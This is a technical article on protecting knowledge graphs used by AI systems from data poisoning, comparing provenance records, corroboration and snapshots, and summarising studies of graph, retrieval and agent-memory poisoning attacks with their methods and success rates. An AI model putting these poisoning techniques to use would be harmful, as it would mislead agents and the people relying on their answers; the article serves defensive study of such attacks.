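# Integrity controls for knowledge graphs: provenance records, independent corroboration and versioned snapshots against data poisoning

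## How false facts enter a knowledge graph and reach an AI system's answer

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between nodes, which represent things. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, is one example. Others hold medical knowledge, the structure of large software projects or reports of computer attacks. Language models increasingly answer questions from such graphs, and AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions) consult them before acting. A model that reads a false fact can reach a wrong conclusion even when its reasoning is sound, and someone who wants that conclusion may plant the false fact. Security researchers use the term data poisoning for deliberately placing false or misleading data where an AI system will learn from it or read it.

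A provenance record attached to each fact shows where it came from. A corroboration rule makes the system rely on a fact only when independent sources support it. Dated copies of the whole graph let its maintainers see what changed and undo it. How well each of these controls works depends on how the false fact entered the graph and how the system reads it.

### What a graph holds and how people build one

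*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines a knowledge graph as a set of nodes, which represent entities, and a set of edges, each of which represents a relation from one node to another. One edge in the paper records that the malware Mirai launches a certain kind of attack. Many writers call an edge a triple because it has a subject, a relation and an object. Nodes and edges can also have properties, such as a date, a percentage or the name of a reviewer. An attacker can falsify a graph by altering a property, without adding anything to the graph.

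A system can combine edges in a knowledge graph to infer facts that nobody stored. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the path from Cardiff to Wales ("located in") and from Wales to the United Kingdom ("contained in"), from which a system can conclude that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom. One bad edge can therefore spoil a conclusion several steps away. In the paper's illustration, a user asks in which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot. One added edge between Manchester and England completes a path to the wrong place, and the system answers "United Kingdom".

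People enter some facts into a knowledge graph by hand, as Wikidata's editors do, and software imports others in bulk from existing datasets. Increasingly, a language model extracts facts from documents. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how GraphRAG, a Microsoft system, does this. Software cuts the documents into chunks, and the model lists the entities and relations it finds in each chunk as triples. Software then merges the triples from all the chunks into one graph and divides it into communities of closely related nodes, and the model summarizes each community. These summaries are derived content, meaning anything the system computes from facts in the graph, and they inherit any errors in those facts.

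### How an AI system reads a graph

An agent can send the database a structured query in a language such as Cypher and get back exactly the nodes and edges that match. Graph-based retrieval software instead finds the entities closest to a user's question and passes them to the language model as text, along with their edges and summaries. GraphRAG offers a local search, which works outward from particular entities, and a global search, which ranks community summaries. LightRAG, an open-source system used in many of the security tests, retrieves passages from the original documents as well as graph data.

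An agent with graph memory both reads from the graph and writes to it. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent retrieves relevant memories, answers or acts, and then stores what it has learned, such as a user's preferences or the result of using a tool. Memory software turns each new statement into entities and relations and merges them with those already in the graph. If several users share one memory, a relation that enters during one person's conversation can later appear as evidence in another's.

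### An invented example

In this invented example, a manufacturer keeps a graph of which companies own which, and an AI agent screens new suppliers against it. The manufacturer excludes any supplier owned, directly or through intermediaries, by a firm on a list of barred owners. Tarnbrook Castings applies to become a supplier. Its owner, Oskeld Holdings, is on the list, and the graph correctly contains the edge (Tarnbrook Castings, owned by, Oskeld Holdings). Then somebody adds a false edge, (Tarnbrook Castings, owned by, Merrowby Group), with a property that dates the ownership from last month. Merrowby is a respectable company with dozens of true edges in the graph.

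The agent looks up Tarnbrook, finds two owners, takes the later one as current, traces Merrowby's owners, finds nobody on the list and approves the supplier. Each step is reasonable, and a human clerk with the same two records might well do the same. A credit check or a summary of Merrowby's subsidiaries would also use the false edge. An attacker could also shut out an honest competitor by adding a false edge from it to Oskeld.

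### Three ways in

Suppose the manufacturer's graph grows partly from trade news that software collects from the web. A fabricated notice of Tarnbrook's sale could then add the false edge without anyone editing the database. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, assume an attacker who can publish text where a crawler will find it and can question the system like any other user, but has no further access. Wen and colleagues consider a less conspicuous attack, in which someone changes a few words in a source that the graph's builders already trust, such as a Wikipedia article.

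False facts can also enter an AI agent's graph memory through conversation. The attack that Luo and colleagues tested requires a memory shared between users. The attacker, who has a regular user account, sends one ordinary message, from which the memory software extracts a false relation. Another user's agent later retrieves it. On Mem0, a widely used memory framework, the attack succeeded 93.8 percent of the time on average across three datasets, 50.3 percentage points more often than the best earlier attack. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) singles out persistent memory as a concern because one successful attack can also affect later interactions.

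An attacker who can write directly to the graph does not need to plant false documents. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a graph of a large body of software code that programming agents query through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The connection used one shared database session without permissions for individual users, so any logged-in user of the tool could also write to the graph. An insider would need only that login, while an outsider would have to trick an employee into running a query or compromise the process that loads data into the graph. Some graphs grant write access by design. Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary users can edit Wikidata, where adding a fact tends to require fewer permissions than deleting or changing one.

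The remaining route is through data suppliers. Xi and colleagues note that in fast-moving fields such as computer security, a useful graph has to take in new threat reports from open sources, and some of those are false. Biomedical graphs rely on curated sources, but as they grow, builders turn to third-party datasets, which are also prone to misinformation. The invented manufacturer might import a monthly file from a commercial ownership register that contains the false Merrowby edge among thousands of true ones. Nobody at the manufacturer would have done anything wrong, and its logs would show a routine import from an approved provider.

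### Planted facts, planted instructions and poisoned training data

Prompt injection is a different attack, which hides commands in text that a model will read, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and succeeds when the model follows them. The Merrowby edge contains no command, so software that scans for suspicious commands won't detect it. Graphs that a model extracts from text even offer some protection against injected commands. Chen and colleagues report that such commands don't enter GraphRAG's graph because they name no meaningful entities or relations, so the extraction step skips them. False facts do get through, because the extraction step is designed to collect factual claims.

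Poisoned training data changes a model's weights, so the harm persists wherever the model is used. Graph poisoning leaves the model unchanged, so if the manufacturer deletes the false edge and everything computed from it, the same agent will go back to rejecting Tarnbrook.

A better model may not help. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues hypothesize that stronger reasoning, without better checks on where data came from, leaves systems just as exposed. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence in that direction, as the language models that reasoned better over graphs were also more sensitive to poisoned ones.

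### What the tests measure

Studies in this literature often report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's intended answer. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly when nothing is poisoned, and it falls when a defence interferes with legitimate use.

Researchers measure attack success and clean accuracy in different ways, and the differences are large enough to change a comparison. The success-rate formula in *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts any wrong answer as a success, so questions that the system would have got wrong anyway raise the figure. Chen and colleagues count only answers that support the attacker's target. They also report a conditional rate, restricted to questions that the unpoisoned system answers correctly, which lowers their own attack's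 success on GraphRAG's local search from 72.2 to 63.1 percent. Liang and colleagues use "clean accuracy" to mean how far answers to untargeted questions survive the attack. Their figure of 100 percent means that the attack left those answers intact, and does not measure how much a defence would reduce accuracy.

Refusals cause the most confusion about attack success rates, because a system that declines every question has a rate of zero. A thesis by He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested defences on a system that answers questions about British building rules. Every configuration that included a final check on the answer refused between 69 and 80 percent of the poisoned questions, and clean accuracy fell by up to 74 points. The thesis concludes that a low success rate should always be read alongside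 the refusal rate and clean accuracy, which seems right.

### How small a change suffices

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report that an attacker needs as few as one or two changes per objective to poison a code graph of about 42 million nodes. In their main test, they added three linked nodes describing a chain of program functions, including a nonexistent one that cleans user input before it reaches a database. They then asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 30 times each, whether the program was protected against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through user input. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269. Without the planted nodes, an agent had correctly reported that it could not confirm any protection.

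In the main test, the database tool gave a fixed reply whatever the model asked, so the planted nodes always reached the model. A repeat with a live database gave consistent results. Six of the 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 hedged, but the researchers counted them as acceptance because their conclusion was unchanged. Excluding those six lowers that model's acceptance rate to 80 percent and leaves the other eight models at 100 percent.

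The wording of the question mattered more. The main test asked a yes-or-no question. When the researchers instead asked three of the models to analyse the function's security in general, acceptance fell to 3.3, 6.9 and 55.2 percent. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues argue that agents mostly ask yes-or-no questions, and the supplier check in the invented example is one.

Success also depended on the quality of the forgery. Nodes with clumsy names failed on all three models they were tried on, and passable ones with some detail out of place worked in 15 to 32 percent of trials. Planted examples of plainly insecure code, which the models could recognise as bad practice from their training, succeeded at most 20 percent of the time. False ownership is harder to detect, since nothing in a model's general knowledge would make Merrowby an implausible owner. The channel mattered for at least one model,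 GPT-5.1, which rejected the false data every time it appeared as text in the user's message and accepted it every time it arrived as a database query result. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, so the exact rates may not carry over.

In another variant, the researchers altered the properties of one existing node, without adding any new ones, so that it appeared to have passed a security review. The three models they tested accepted the altered record in all but one of 178 valid trials.

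The three false nodes were a tiny share of the graph's 42 million, but an agent that asks about one function reads only the nodes around that function, and there the false nodes were most of the evidence. Zhao and colleagues worked with much smaller graphs, about 4,200 edges per question, and added at most 20 false edges. They tested four systems on a standard set of questions and scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of given answers that are right with the share of right answers that are given. The worst-hit system fell from 70 to 38 percent, and the other three lost between 6 and 17 points. Twenty random edges lowered the worst-hit system's score by only about 3 points, so the drop came mainly from where the false edges were placed. The software retrieved at least one planted edge for more than 90 percent of the attacked questions, but this did not always lead to a wrong answer.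 Of the two systems that retrieve whole reasoning paths, the more robust one had a general-purpose model choose among candidate answers, which Zhao and colleagues suspect helped.

Where a model builds the graph from text, an attacker can damage it by changing a few words. Wen and colleagues changed 60 words in a text of 134,072, under 0.05 percent, and accuracy fell from 95 to 50 percent on GraphRAG and from 90 to 45 percent on LightRAG. The edits made pronouns and other references ambiguous, without planting any particular falsehood, so the extraction model no longer recognised several mentions as the same entity and the graph fragmented. On one of the texts, only about 28 percent of GraphRAG's original edges survived. Some of that change may be ordinary, since a model rarely extracts the same graph twice from the same text, but swapping words for synonyms lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10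 points. The test used only 20 to 30 questions per document; on 20 questions, the GraphRAG drop is from 19 right answers to 10.

A second attack in the same paper aimed at chosen answers and succeeded on about 91 percent of targeted questions, with edits averaging a few hundred words or fewer per document. Wen and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot see the finished graph. Chen and colleagues evidently doubt this, since they left the attack out of their comparison, saying it requires full knowledge of the database.

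### Why graphs blunt ordinary poisoning, and what gets through

Planted text that reliably causes wrong answers in a plain document-search system does so less often in one that uses a graph. Liang and colleagues tested both kinds of system with PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants a ready-made wrong answer for each question. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the attack succeeded 88.4 percent of the time with plain retrieval and 57.6 percent with GraphRAG. On medical questions the gap was narrower, at 69.5 and 58.9 percent.

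Graph-based retrieval may resist poisoning for two reasons. When the extraction model processes true and false statements together, it tends to record the more coherent account and drop the rest. The retrieval step then favours relations between well-connected entities, and a newly invented entity has few connections. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026), which compared 432 configurations, found graph-based retrieval generally more resistant to poisoning than BM25, a standard form of keyword search.

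This protection is incomplete because many questions depend on the same edge, and an attacker who replaces that edge affects all of them at once. Liang and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this. Each piece of poison affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, and the attack succeeded up to 98 percent of the time by their lenient measure.

KEPo, the attack by Chen and colleagues, instead plants text that presents the false fact as a later change, so the text does not contradict the stored fact. The forged sale notice in the invented example works this way, since it is consistent with Oskeld having owned Tarnbrook before the sale. The table gives success rates from Chen and colleagues, averaged over three sets of questions.

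| System and search mode | PoisonedRAG | KEPo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain document retrieval | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 (another graph-based system) | 45.6% | 61.7% |

The graph makes the older attack much less successful. An attack designed for graphs recovers much of that loss, but on all of these systems it still succeeds slightly less often than either attack does on plain documents. Global search is the hardest target, probably because a little planted text barely changes the summary of a large community.

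He's thesis, the newest of these studies, compared attacks through shared relations with ordinary text poisoning on one LightRAG installation, planting the same number of passages per question. Its preregistered plan predicted that the relation attacks would do better, but they succeeded on 22 of 150 targets, against 33 for text poisoning. Both rates are far below those in the other studies, probably in part because of a strict scoring rule. The thesis tested only one system, one model and one body of regulations. In all 18 trials of forged updates, answers repeated the fabricated amendment notices, though they often gave the correct value too. The thesis describes the graph as a second attack surface, which fits LightRAG's design, because the system reads both the documents and the graph and poison can reach the model through either.

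### Where each control acts

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list five conditions that make a system vulnerable to their attack. Two of them are missing controls: the graph keeps no record of where individual entries came from, and nothing checks entries against an authoritative source. (They also tried several defences, with mixed results.)

A provenance record shows who or what asserted an edge, from which source, when and by which process. It has to exist from the moment of admission so that edges can be checked at that point. The manufacturer could refuse ownership edges from unlisted websites, which would keep the forged sale notice out of the graph. The agent can use the same record when it reads the graph to ignore or discount edges from weak sources.

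Corroboration can also apply at either point, but it matters most just before an action. The agent would approve Tarnbrook only if sources in different control domains agreed that Merrowby owns it. A control domain is everything one attacker would gain by compromising a single party. Without that agreement, the agent would abstain and pass the case to a person. Corroboration is the only one of the three controls that might work against the corrupted register file, whose provenance record would be accurate and name an approved provider.

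Snapshots are fixed, dated versions of the whole graph, and they are most useful after somebody suspects a problem. Comparing two of them produces a delta, a list of the edges added, removed or changed between them, which would include Tarnbrook's new owner. The manufacturer could then roll back to an earlier snapshot, which also discards every legitimate change made since, or remove only the false edge and what the system derived from it. Selective removal requires knowing which summaries, inferred edges and approvals depended on Merrowby.

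## What a provenance record on an edge contains and what it can prove

The manufacturer can trace what depended on the Merrowby edge only if its software recorded enough when the edge arrived. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". For one edge, that information takes about eight fields. The table shows a full record for the false edge, assuming it came from the forged sale notice. All the values are invented.

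| Field | Value for (Tarnbrook Castings, owned by, Merrowby Group), since 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Source | "Merrowby completes Tarnbrook purchase", *Foundry Trade Wire* |
| Passage | Second paragraph, first two sentences |
| Times | Published 16 November 2026; fetched 17 November, 06:10; written to the graph 06:14 |
| Extracting process | ownership-extractor 3.1, with the language model's name and the prompt version |
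| Writer | Service account "news-loader" |
| Parent edges | None (read directly from text) |
| Content hash | SHA-256 of the saved article: 9c41…e07b |
| Signature | Made with news-loader's private key over the edge, its start date and every field above |

### The fields one by one

The source and passage let a reviewer find the claim again. For the monthly register file, the passage would be a row number, and without one the reviewer would have to search thousands of rows. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) counts a passage as provenance for a model's answer if the same model, reading that passage alone, gives an equivalent answer. The manufacturer could apply this test by running its extractor on the two cited sentences and checking whether it produces the Merrowby edge again. The test can't catch a model that misreads the same sentence the same way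 every time.

The three times in the record describe the edge's history, while the start date of 2 November is part of what the edge asserts. *Edge Labelled Graphs and Property Graphs; a comparison from the user perspective* (2022) separates metadata about a triple, such as its source, from qualifiers, which add information to the triple. The agent in the invented example chose Merrowby over Oskeld because of a qualifier, so the signature has to cover qualifiers too. A signature over only the subject, relation and object would allow the altered-property attack that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested.

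The version of the extracting process matters when a builder finds a bug. If version 3.1 misreads "in talks to buy" as "bought", the builder can find every edge that version wrote. The writer field is useful only if each writer has a separate account. In Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' code graph, where writers shared a session, the field would have held the same value for everyone.

A content hash is a short number computed from a file so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same number. If the trade wire later edits or deletes its notice, the manufacturer can use the hash to show that its saved copy is the one the extractor read. The writer adds a digital signature to the whole record using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes.

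Ouyang and Hou (2026) built a similar record for AI agents' memory in *Memlineage*. It holds the writer, the time, a hash of the original data, a hash of the prompt the model was reading when it wrote the entry, a list of parent entries and a signature. The software checks each signature against a registry of public keys and drops entries that fail before they reach the model. It must always encode a record as the same sequence of bytes, or an attacker may be able to pass off two different entries under one signature. The registry must also refuse to register a writer twice, since otherwise a partly trusted host could attach an attacker's key to an existing name.

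Signatures on individual edges don't reveal that somebody has deleted an edge, such as the true Oskeld edge, so Ouyang and Hou add an append-only log. The software hashes the entries and repeatedly combines the hashes into a single root hash, so changing any old entry changes the root. Deleting an entry adds a marker with the reason and leaves the original in the log. All of this assumes that the attacker can't read the private keys or tamper with the machine that runs the checks.

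### Attaching the record to the edge

A property graph database such as Neo4j can store the record's fields as properties of the edge. This gets awkward when a second source supports the same fact. If the commercial register also lists Merrowby as the owner, the builder must either add a parallel edge or turn every field into a list, and lists make it easy to lose track of which date belongs to which source.

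RDF, W3C's data model for graphs, stores triples with nowhere to put properties. Its original remedy was reification, which creates a new node to stand for the statement. According to *Foundations of an Alternative Approach to Reification in RDF* (2014), this takes four extra triples for each annotated fact and four matching patterns in every query about a fact's metadata. RDF-star, an extension, lets one triple contain another, so "this triple came from that article" is a single statement.

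According to *Semantic Units* (2023), RDF-star treats all triples with the same subject, relation and object as one triple. If the forged notice and the register file both supplied the Merrowby edge, the graph would hold two sources, two dates and two writers for one triple, with nothing to show which belong together. A corroboration rule that needs to count separate sources, and discount one of them later, can't work from that. A builder can avoid the problem by linking the triple to a separate node for each import.

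RDF 1.2 makes this separate node part of the standard. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) calls the node a reifier and uses it to represent one concrete occurrence of a statement. The notice and the register would each have a reifier with its own source and date, and both reifiers would point to the same proposition. A graph can also describe a proposition without asserting it. W3C's example is the false proposition that the moon is made of cheese. The manufacturer could store the wire's claim about Tarnbrook this way while waiting for a second source, and agents that query only asserted edges wouldn't see it. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) was a Candidate Recommendation in April 2026, which is a late stage but not the final one. Databases have started to adopt RDF 1.2, including Virtuoso, according to OpenLink's *Introducing RDF 1.2 Support in Virtuoso*.

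Named graphs record provenance more coarsely, by grouping triples under one name and attaching the record to that name. Rupp et al. (2022), in *Easy and complex*, argue that this suits provenance because a single process usually creates many statements. The register's monthly file could be one named graph with one record, although the row numbers would have to be stored elsewhere. Outside readers need help interpreting the name, because RDF has no standard way to state that a graph's name identifies its source.

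Wikidata builds provenance records into its data model. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (Vitali and Pasqual, 2026) describes how each Wikidata claim comes with references, qualifiers and a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. Wikidata can also repeat a claim as a plain triple to mark it as factual. An agent that reads only the plain triples gets the claim without its references.

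However the record is attached to the edge, its fields need names that other software understands. W3C's PROV vocabulary supplies them. Its three main classes are entities, activities and agents. The Merrowby edge is an entity, the extraction run that generated it is an activity, the article is another entity that the run used, and news-loader is the agent responsible for the run. PROV's core terms cover origin, time and responsibility, so a builder who wants hashes and signatures has to add them.

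### What the methods cost

| Method | Storage for each edge | Two sources for the same edge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reification | Four triples, plus the fields | Separate node for each |
| RDF-star | The fields, as statements about the triple | Mixed together unless the builder adds nodes |
| RDF 1.2 reifier | One linking triple, plus the fields | Separate reifier for each |
| Named graph | A graph name; fields stored once per graph | Separate graph for each |
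| Property-graph edge | The fields | Parallel edges or lists |

*Full Traceability and Provenance for Knowledge Graphs* (Dibowski, 2024) describes software used inside Bosch that copies every change to a graph into a second graph, along with the time, the activity and the person responsible. The second graph links each changed triple to a node for its batch, so it stores the batch's details only once. Changing a single triple adds nine triples to the second graph. In two years of data on heating systems, where an average change touched 476 triples, the provenance details added only 1.9 percent.

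That percentage is relative to the number of changes. The graph held 63,799 triples at the end, while its history held 5.16 million, about 80 times as many. A graph that grows without much rewriting would have a much lower ratio, but this figure doesn't justify planning for only two percent extra.

In Dibowski's tests, recording a change took 0.1 to 2.1 seconds. Listing changes from a period with 1.9 million updated triples took 164 seconds on the Fuseki database and 25 seconds on Stardog. Restricting the list to a single node cut these times to 3.8 and 0.2 seconds, which is closer to what an agent needs when it checks one supplier. Signing adds little time, since Ouyang and Hou measured less than a millisecond per operation.

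The choice of database can matter more than the choice of method. *Exposing Provenance Metadata Using Different RDF Models* (2015) compared several older ways of attaching provenance records on three databases. Two queries ran about 100 times faster when each statement had its own uniquely named relation than when an extra node stood for the relationship, but on Stardog the two methods performed about equally. The test is more than ten years old, and I expect the gaps to differ today, so builders need to measure performance on the database they intend to use.

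### Edges that the system computes

The record of an inferred edge must show which edges it was derived from. Suppose Merrowby's annual report states that Calder Trust owns Merrowby. A rule that follows ownership chains then adds an ownership edge from Calder Trust to Tarnbrook. Let *n* be the forged notice's support for the edge from Merrowby to Tarnbrook, *r* the register file's support for the same edge, and *p* the annual report's support for the edge from Calder Trust to Merrowby. The inferred edge needs *p* and either *n* or *r*.

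Database theorists write this as a formula, multiplying inputs that a conclusion needs jointly and adding alternatives:

(*n* + *r*) · *p* = *n* · *p* + *r* · *p*

They call the approach provenance semirings, a semiring being any set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow a few familiar rules, including the one that lets the brackets above open. The software computes the formula once, and then different values answer different questions:

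- To see what survives a deletion, put in 1 for each input that remains and 0 for each one removed, reading addition as "or" and multiplication as "and". With *n* = 0 the conclusion stands, because *r* · *p* is still 1. With *p* = 0 it falls.
- To count the ways of reaching the conclusion, put in 1 everywhere and do ordinary arithmetic. The answer is 2.
- To grade trust, take the lowest value in each product and the highest across the sum. If *n* is 0.2, *r* is 0.7 and *p* is 0.9, the conclusion gets 0.7.

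The formula is only as reliable as the records it is built from. If the register's staff copied their entry from the forged notice, *r* should be *n* · *c*, where *c* stands for the copying. The conclusion becomes *n* · *p* + *n* · *c* · *p*, which is 0 when *n* is 0. If the graph doesn't record the copying, it will show two independent routes to the conclusion when both depend on the notice.

When a language model writes the new fact, no rule shows which inputs it needed. Ouyang and Hou estimate how strongly each earlier entry influenced the new one, from 0 to 1, and give the new entry the worst trust label among those whose influence exceeds a threshold. This treats every influential input as a joint requirement, so a fact with one good source and one bad alternative gets the bad label, even though it would still have support without the bad source. That errs on the safe side when an agent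 is about to act, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to delete.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traces the recorded ancestry of each memory to its origins and multiplies several factors into one trust score, including the reliability of the sources and of the agent that wrote the memory. A summary of a summary of a poisoned document therefore scores low even if its own text looks harmless. The next section covers tests of how well such scores protect a system.

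### Four claims that people run together

A provenance record can be relevant to four separate claims: the edge has a record, the record is authentic, the source supports the edge, and the edge is true. An attacker can make the first three true and still poison the graph.

The first claim is the easiest to measure. Over 70 percent of Wikidata's statements have at least one reference, and some older studies of verifiability counted only this. *RQSS* (2024), a scoring system for the quality of Wikidata's references, scores them high on accuracy and availability and lower on completeness and verifiability. A missing record is still a useful warning, because a rule that rejects edges without records will block the Merrowby edge if an insider adds it directly and leaves the fields blank.

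A more careful insider will invent a record that cites the national company register. Signatures help here, because the insider can't sign as the register's loader without its key. But the signature in the table belongs to the manufacturer's own news-loader. It proves that this software wrote the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the loader signs records for forged and genuine articles alike. If the register signed each row itself, which would be an attestation, the manufacturer could detect a file that somebody had altered on the way, but not a false row that the register's own staff had entered.

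Ouyang and Hou tested signatures as the only defence against three scripted attacks on an agent's memory. Signatures stopped the attack whose entries came from an unregistered writer. They failed against entries that the agent had accepted through a normal route and signed with its own key. They also failed when the attacker planted only the ingredients of a harmful memory in outside documents and the agent's summaries combined them, because each summary was an authentic entry by a registered writer.

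The last two claims, about the source and about the truth, are independent. Vitali and Pasqual's example is that Archbishop Ussher dated the creation of the Earth to 4004 BC, which is a correct attribution of a false claim. The statement "According to Giorgio Vasari, Picasso painted *Guernica*" has the opposite fault, because Picasso did paint it but Vasari died three centuries before Picasso was born. Vitali and Pasqual also object that the neutral phrase "according to" hides whether the source proved something, believed it or merely supposed it. For the manufacturer, a notice that a sale is complete and a rumour that one is likely should not produce the same edge.

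### Checking that the source supports the edge

Wikidata has more than a billion statements with references, too many for its editors to read. *ProVe* presents software that checks whether a cited web page supports the statement that cites it. The software does not judge whether the statement is true.

ProVe works in four steps. A language model first turns the triple into an English sentence, since labels can be ambiguous, as in (John, child, Paul), where either could be the parent. The software then extracts the text of the page and cuts it into passages of one or two sentences. A second model scores each passage for relevance to the sentence, and the software keeps the five highest-scoring. Finally, a third model estimates whether each passage supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither, and a small classifier combines the results into one verdict with a probability.

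The test set held 416 pairs of a Wikidata statement and a web page cited for it, drawn evenly from 32 groups of websites. It excluded PDFs, pages in other languages and references that software can check directly against a database. ProVe's verdict on whether the page supported the statement was right 79.4 percent of the time. It was right 87.5 percent of the time on pages that state the fact in ordinary sentences and 66.6 percent on pages that only imply it.

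The overall figure is less impressive than it looks because about nine in ten of the pages did support their statements, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored about 90 percent. The averaged precision and recall figures imply that ProVe caught a bit under half of the pages that gave no support, and that only about one in five of its warnings was correct. It did much better where the supporting pages stated the fact plainly, catching roughly three quarters of the unsupportive pages with about 70 percent of its warnings correct. People also helped with the first step, picking a better label for the relation in about 30 percent of cases and correcting a further 7.6 percent of the sentences by hand.

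ProVe is poor at recognising when a source outright contradicts a claim. Its models were trained on a dataset in which annotators had altered claims to make them false, often producing claims that no graph would contain. Real errors tend to be plainer, like the Wikidata birth date of 23 March 1796 for Robert Brunton, where the cited source gives 10 February. ProVe also ignores qualifiers, so for the Merrowby edge it would check that the notice reports the purchase but would not check the date, which is the detail that influenced the agent.

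Today's language models are far stronger than those in ProVe and would probably do better at all of these tasks. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) applies newer models to similar checks, including on 3,438 biomedical statements, half of them false. In one use, when a Wikidata statement lacks a required reference, the software searches the web for a document to check it against. This is reasonable for catching honest mistakes but risky against someone who can publish web pages, because the search may find an article they planted.

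A checker of this kind can catch an extraction error or a record that cites a genuine document for something the document doesn't contain. Even a perfectly accurate one would pass the forged sale notice, because the notice does state that Merrowby bought Tarnbrook.

### What current graph systems keep, and where the trail ends

The 2025 releases of the common graph tools recorded only some of these fields. GraphRAG stored a description and a weight for each relationship, along with the identifiers of the text chunks it came from, and each chunk pointed to its document. LightRAG kept chunk identifiers and file paths. Graphiti, an open-source tool for agents' graph memory, listed the messages or documents behind each fact and recorded separately when the fact was true and when the system learned of it or retired it. Neo4j stored whatever properties the builder chose and added nothing about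 origin by itself. None of the four signed its edges by default. These details change between releases, so a builder should check the version they run.

Chunk identifiers work well for tracing a fact from a single document, but less well for a merged description. When several chunks mention the same relationship, GraphRAG has a language model combine their descriptions into one, and LightRAG does the same once there is enough text. Suppose seven articles mention Tarnbrook and Merrowby. Six report that Merrowby buys castings from Tarnbrook, and the forged one reports that Merrowby acquired Tarnbrook. The merged description might read "Merrowby, a long-standing customer, acquired Tarnbrook in November 2026", with seven identifiers attached. Nothing links the word "acquired" to the one article it came from, and a reviewer who sees seven sources may well take them as seven confirmations of the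 acquisition.

One remedy is to avoid merging. Wang and colleagues' system stores every new memory as a separate entry with its own ancestry, even when two entries mean the same thing. This preserves the provenance of each entry but fills the store with near-duplicates. The system was also built to track what agents did during a task, which is simpler than maintaining a graph of facts.

Ouyang and Hou instead let the model combine entries and then estimate how much each one influenced the result, which becomes harder with every round of summarising. In one scripted test, the estimated influence started at 0.9 and fell by 30 percent at each further step, to about 0.22 by the fifth. A threshold of 0.30 looked safe after one step but would have lost the connection to the untrusted source by the fifth, and Ouyang and Hou recommend 0.10 or lower for chains of that length. If no parent entry exceeds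 the threshold, their software labels the new entry trusted by default. They acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the check by pushing every estimate below the threshold, and that defaulting to "untrusted" would close this gap but wrongly flag more legitimate entries.

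## Filtering and weighting facts by origin: what the tests found

Software can use a provenance record to filter facts or to weight them. A hard filter accepts facts only from sources on an approved list. A weight keeps every fact but makes those from trusted sources count for more, either when the system ranks what to retrieve or when the model reads it. In the invented example, a weight would put the forged sale notice at a disadvantage, but the system might still favor it over the true Oskeld edge because it closely matches the question.

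### Scores for threat reports

Security researchers were early to weight facts by origin because so much of their material comes from open sources. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) proposed a reputation score for incoming material. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports, then used it to write fake reports from an opening sentence. One fake described the Chinese state-backed group APT41 as Russian and based in Moscow, alongside partly true details. Professional threat hunters were as likely to believe the fakes as the genuine reports. When the researchers fed the fakes to software that builds a security knowledge graph, queries to the graph returned wrong conclusions.

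Later that year, some of the same researchers turned to provenance in *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs* (Mitra, Piplai and colleagues, 2021). They linked everything in a cybersecurity knowledge graph to the report it came from, and recorded that report's web address, publisher, author, country, date and type. They gave blogs a preset score of 0.3 and after-action reports, in which professionals analyse an attack once it is over, a score of 0.7. Publishers and authors scored higher the more often they appeared. An attacker could probably earn a better score by publishing a lot, or by presenting a fake as an after-action report. The researchers demonstrated the system on two genuine reports and some queries that traced facts to their sources. They planted no false reports, so the paper offers no evidence on how well the scores would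 work against poisoning.

### Labels that the model reads

Liang and colleagues tested weighting facts by origin under attack, after defences that ignore origin had failed against their shared-relation attack. Among the failed defences, rewording the user's question lowered attack success by at most 2.9 points, and letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8. They also tried to spot planted passages by their perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. Catching 80 percent of the more detectable of two sets of poisoned text also meant flagging 60 percent of the clean text.

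They then added a sentence to each passage before GraphRAG indexed it, rating the passage's trustworthiness as 3 out of 5 if it was questionable and 5 out of 5 if it was clean. Attack success on MuSiQue, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 89.2 to 45.7 percent. Some attacks still worked because the system could still retrieve the labelled poison and the model could still base its answer on it.

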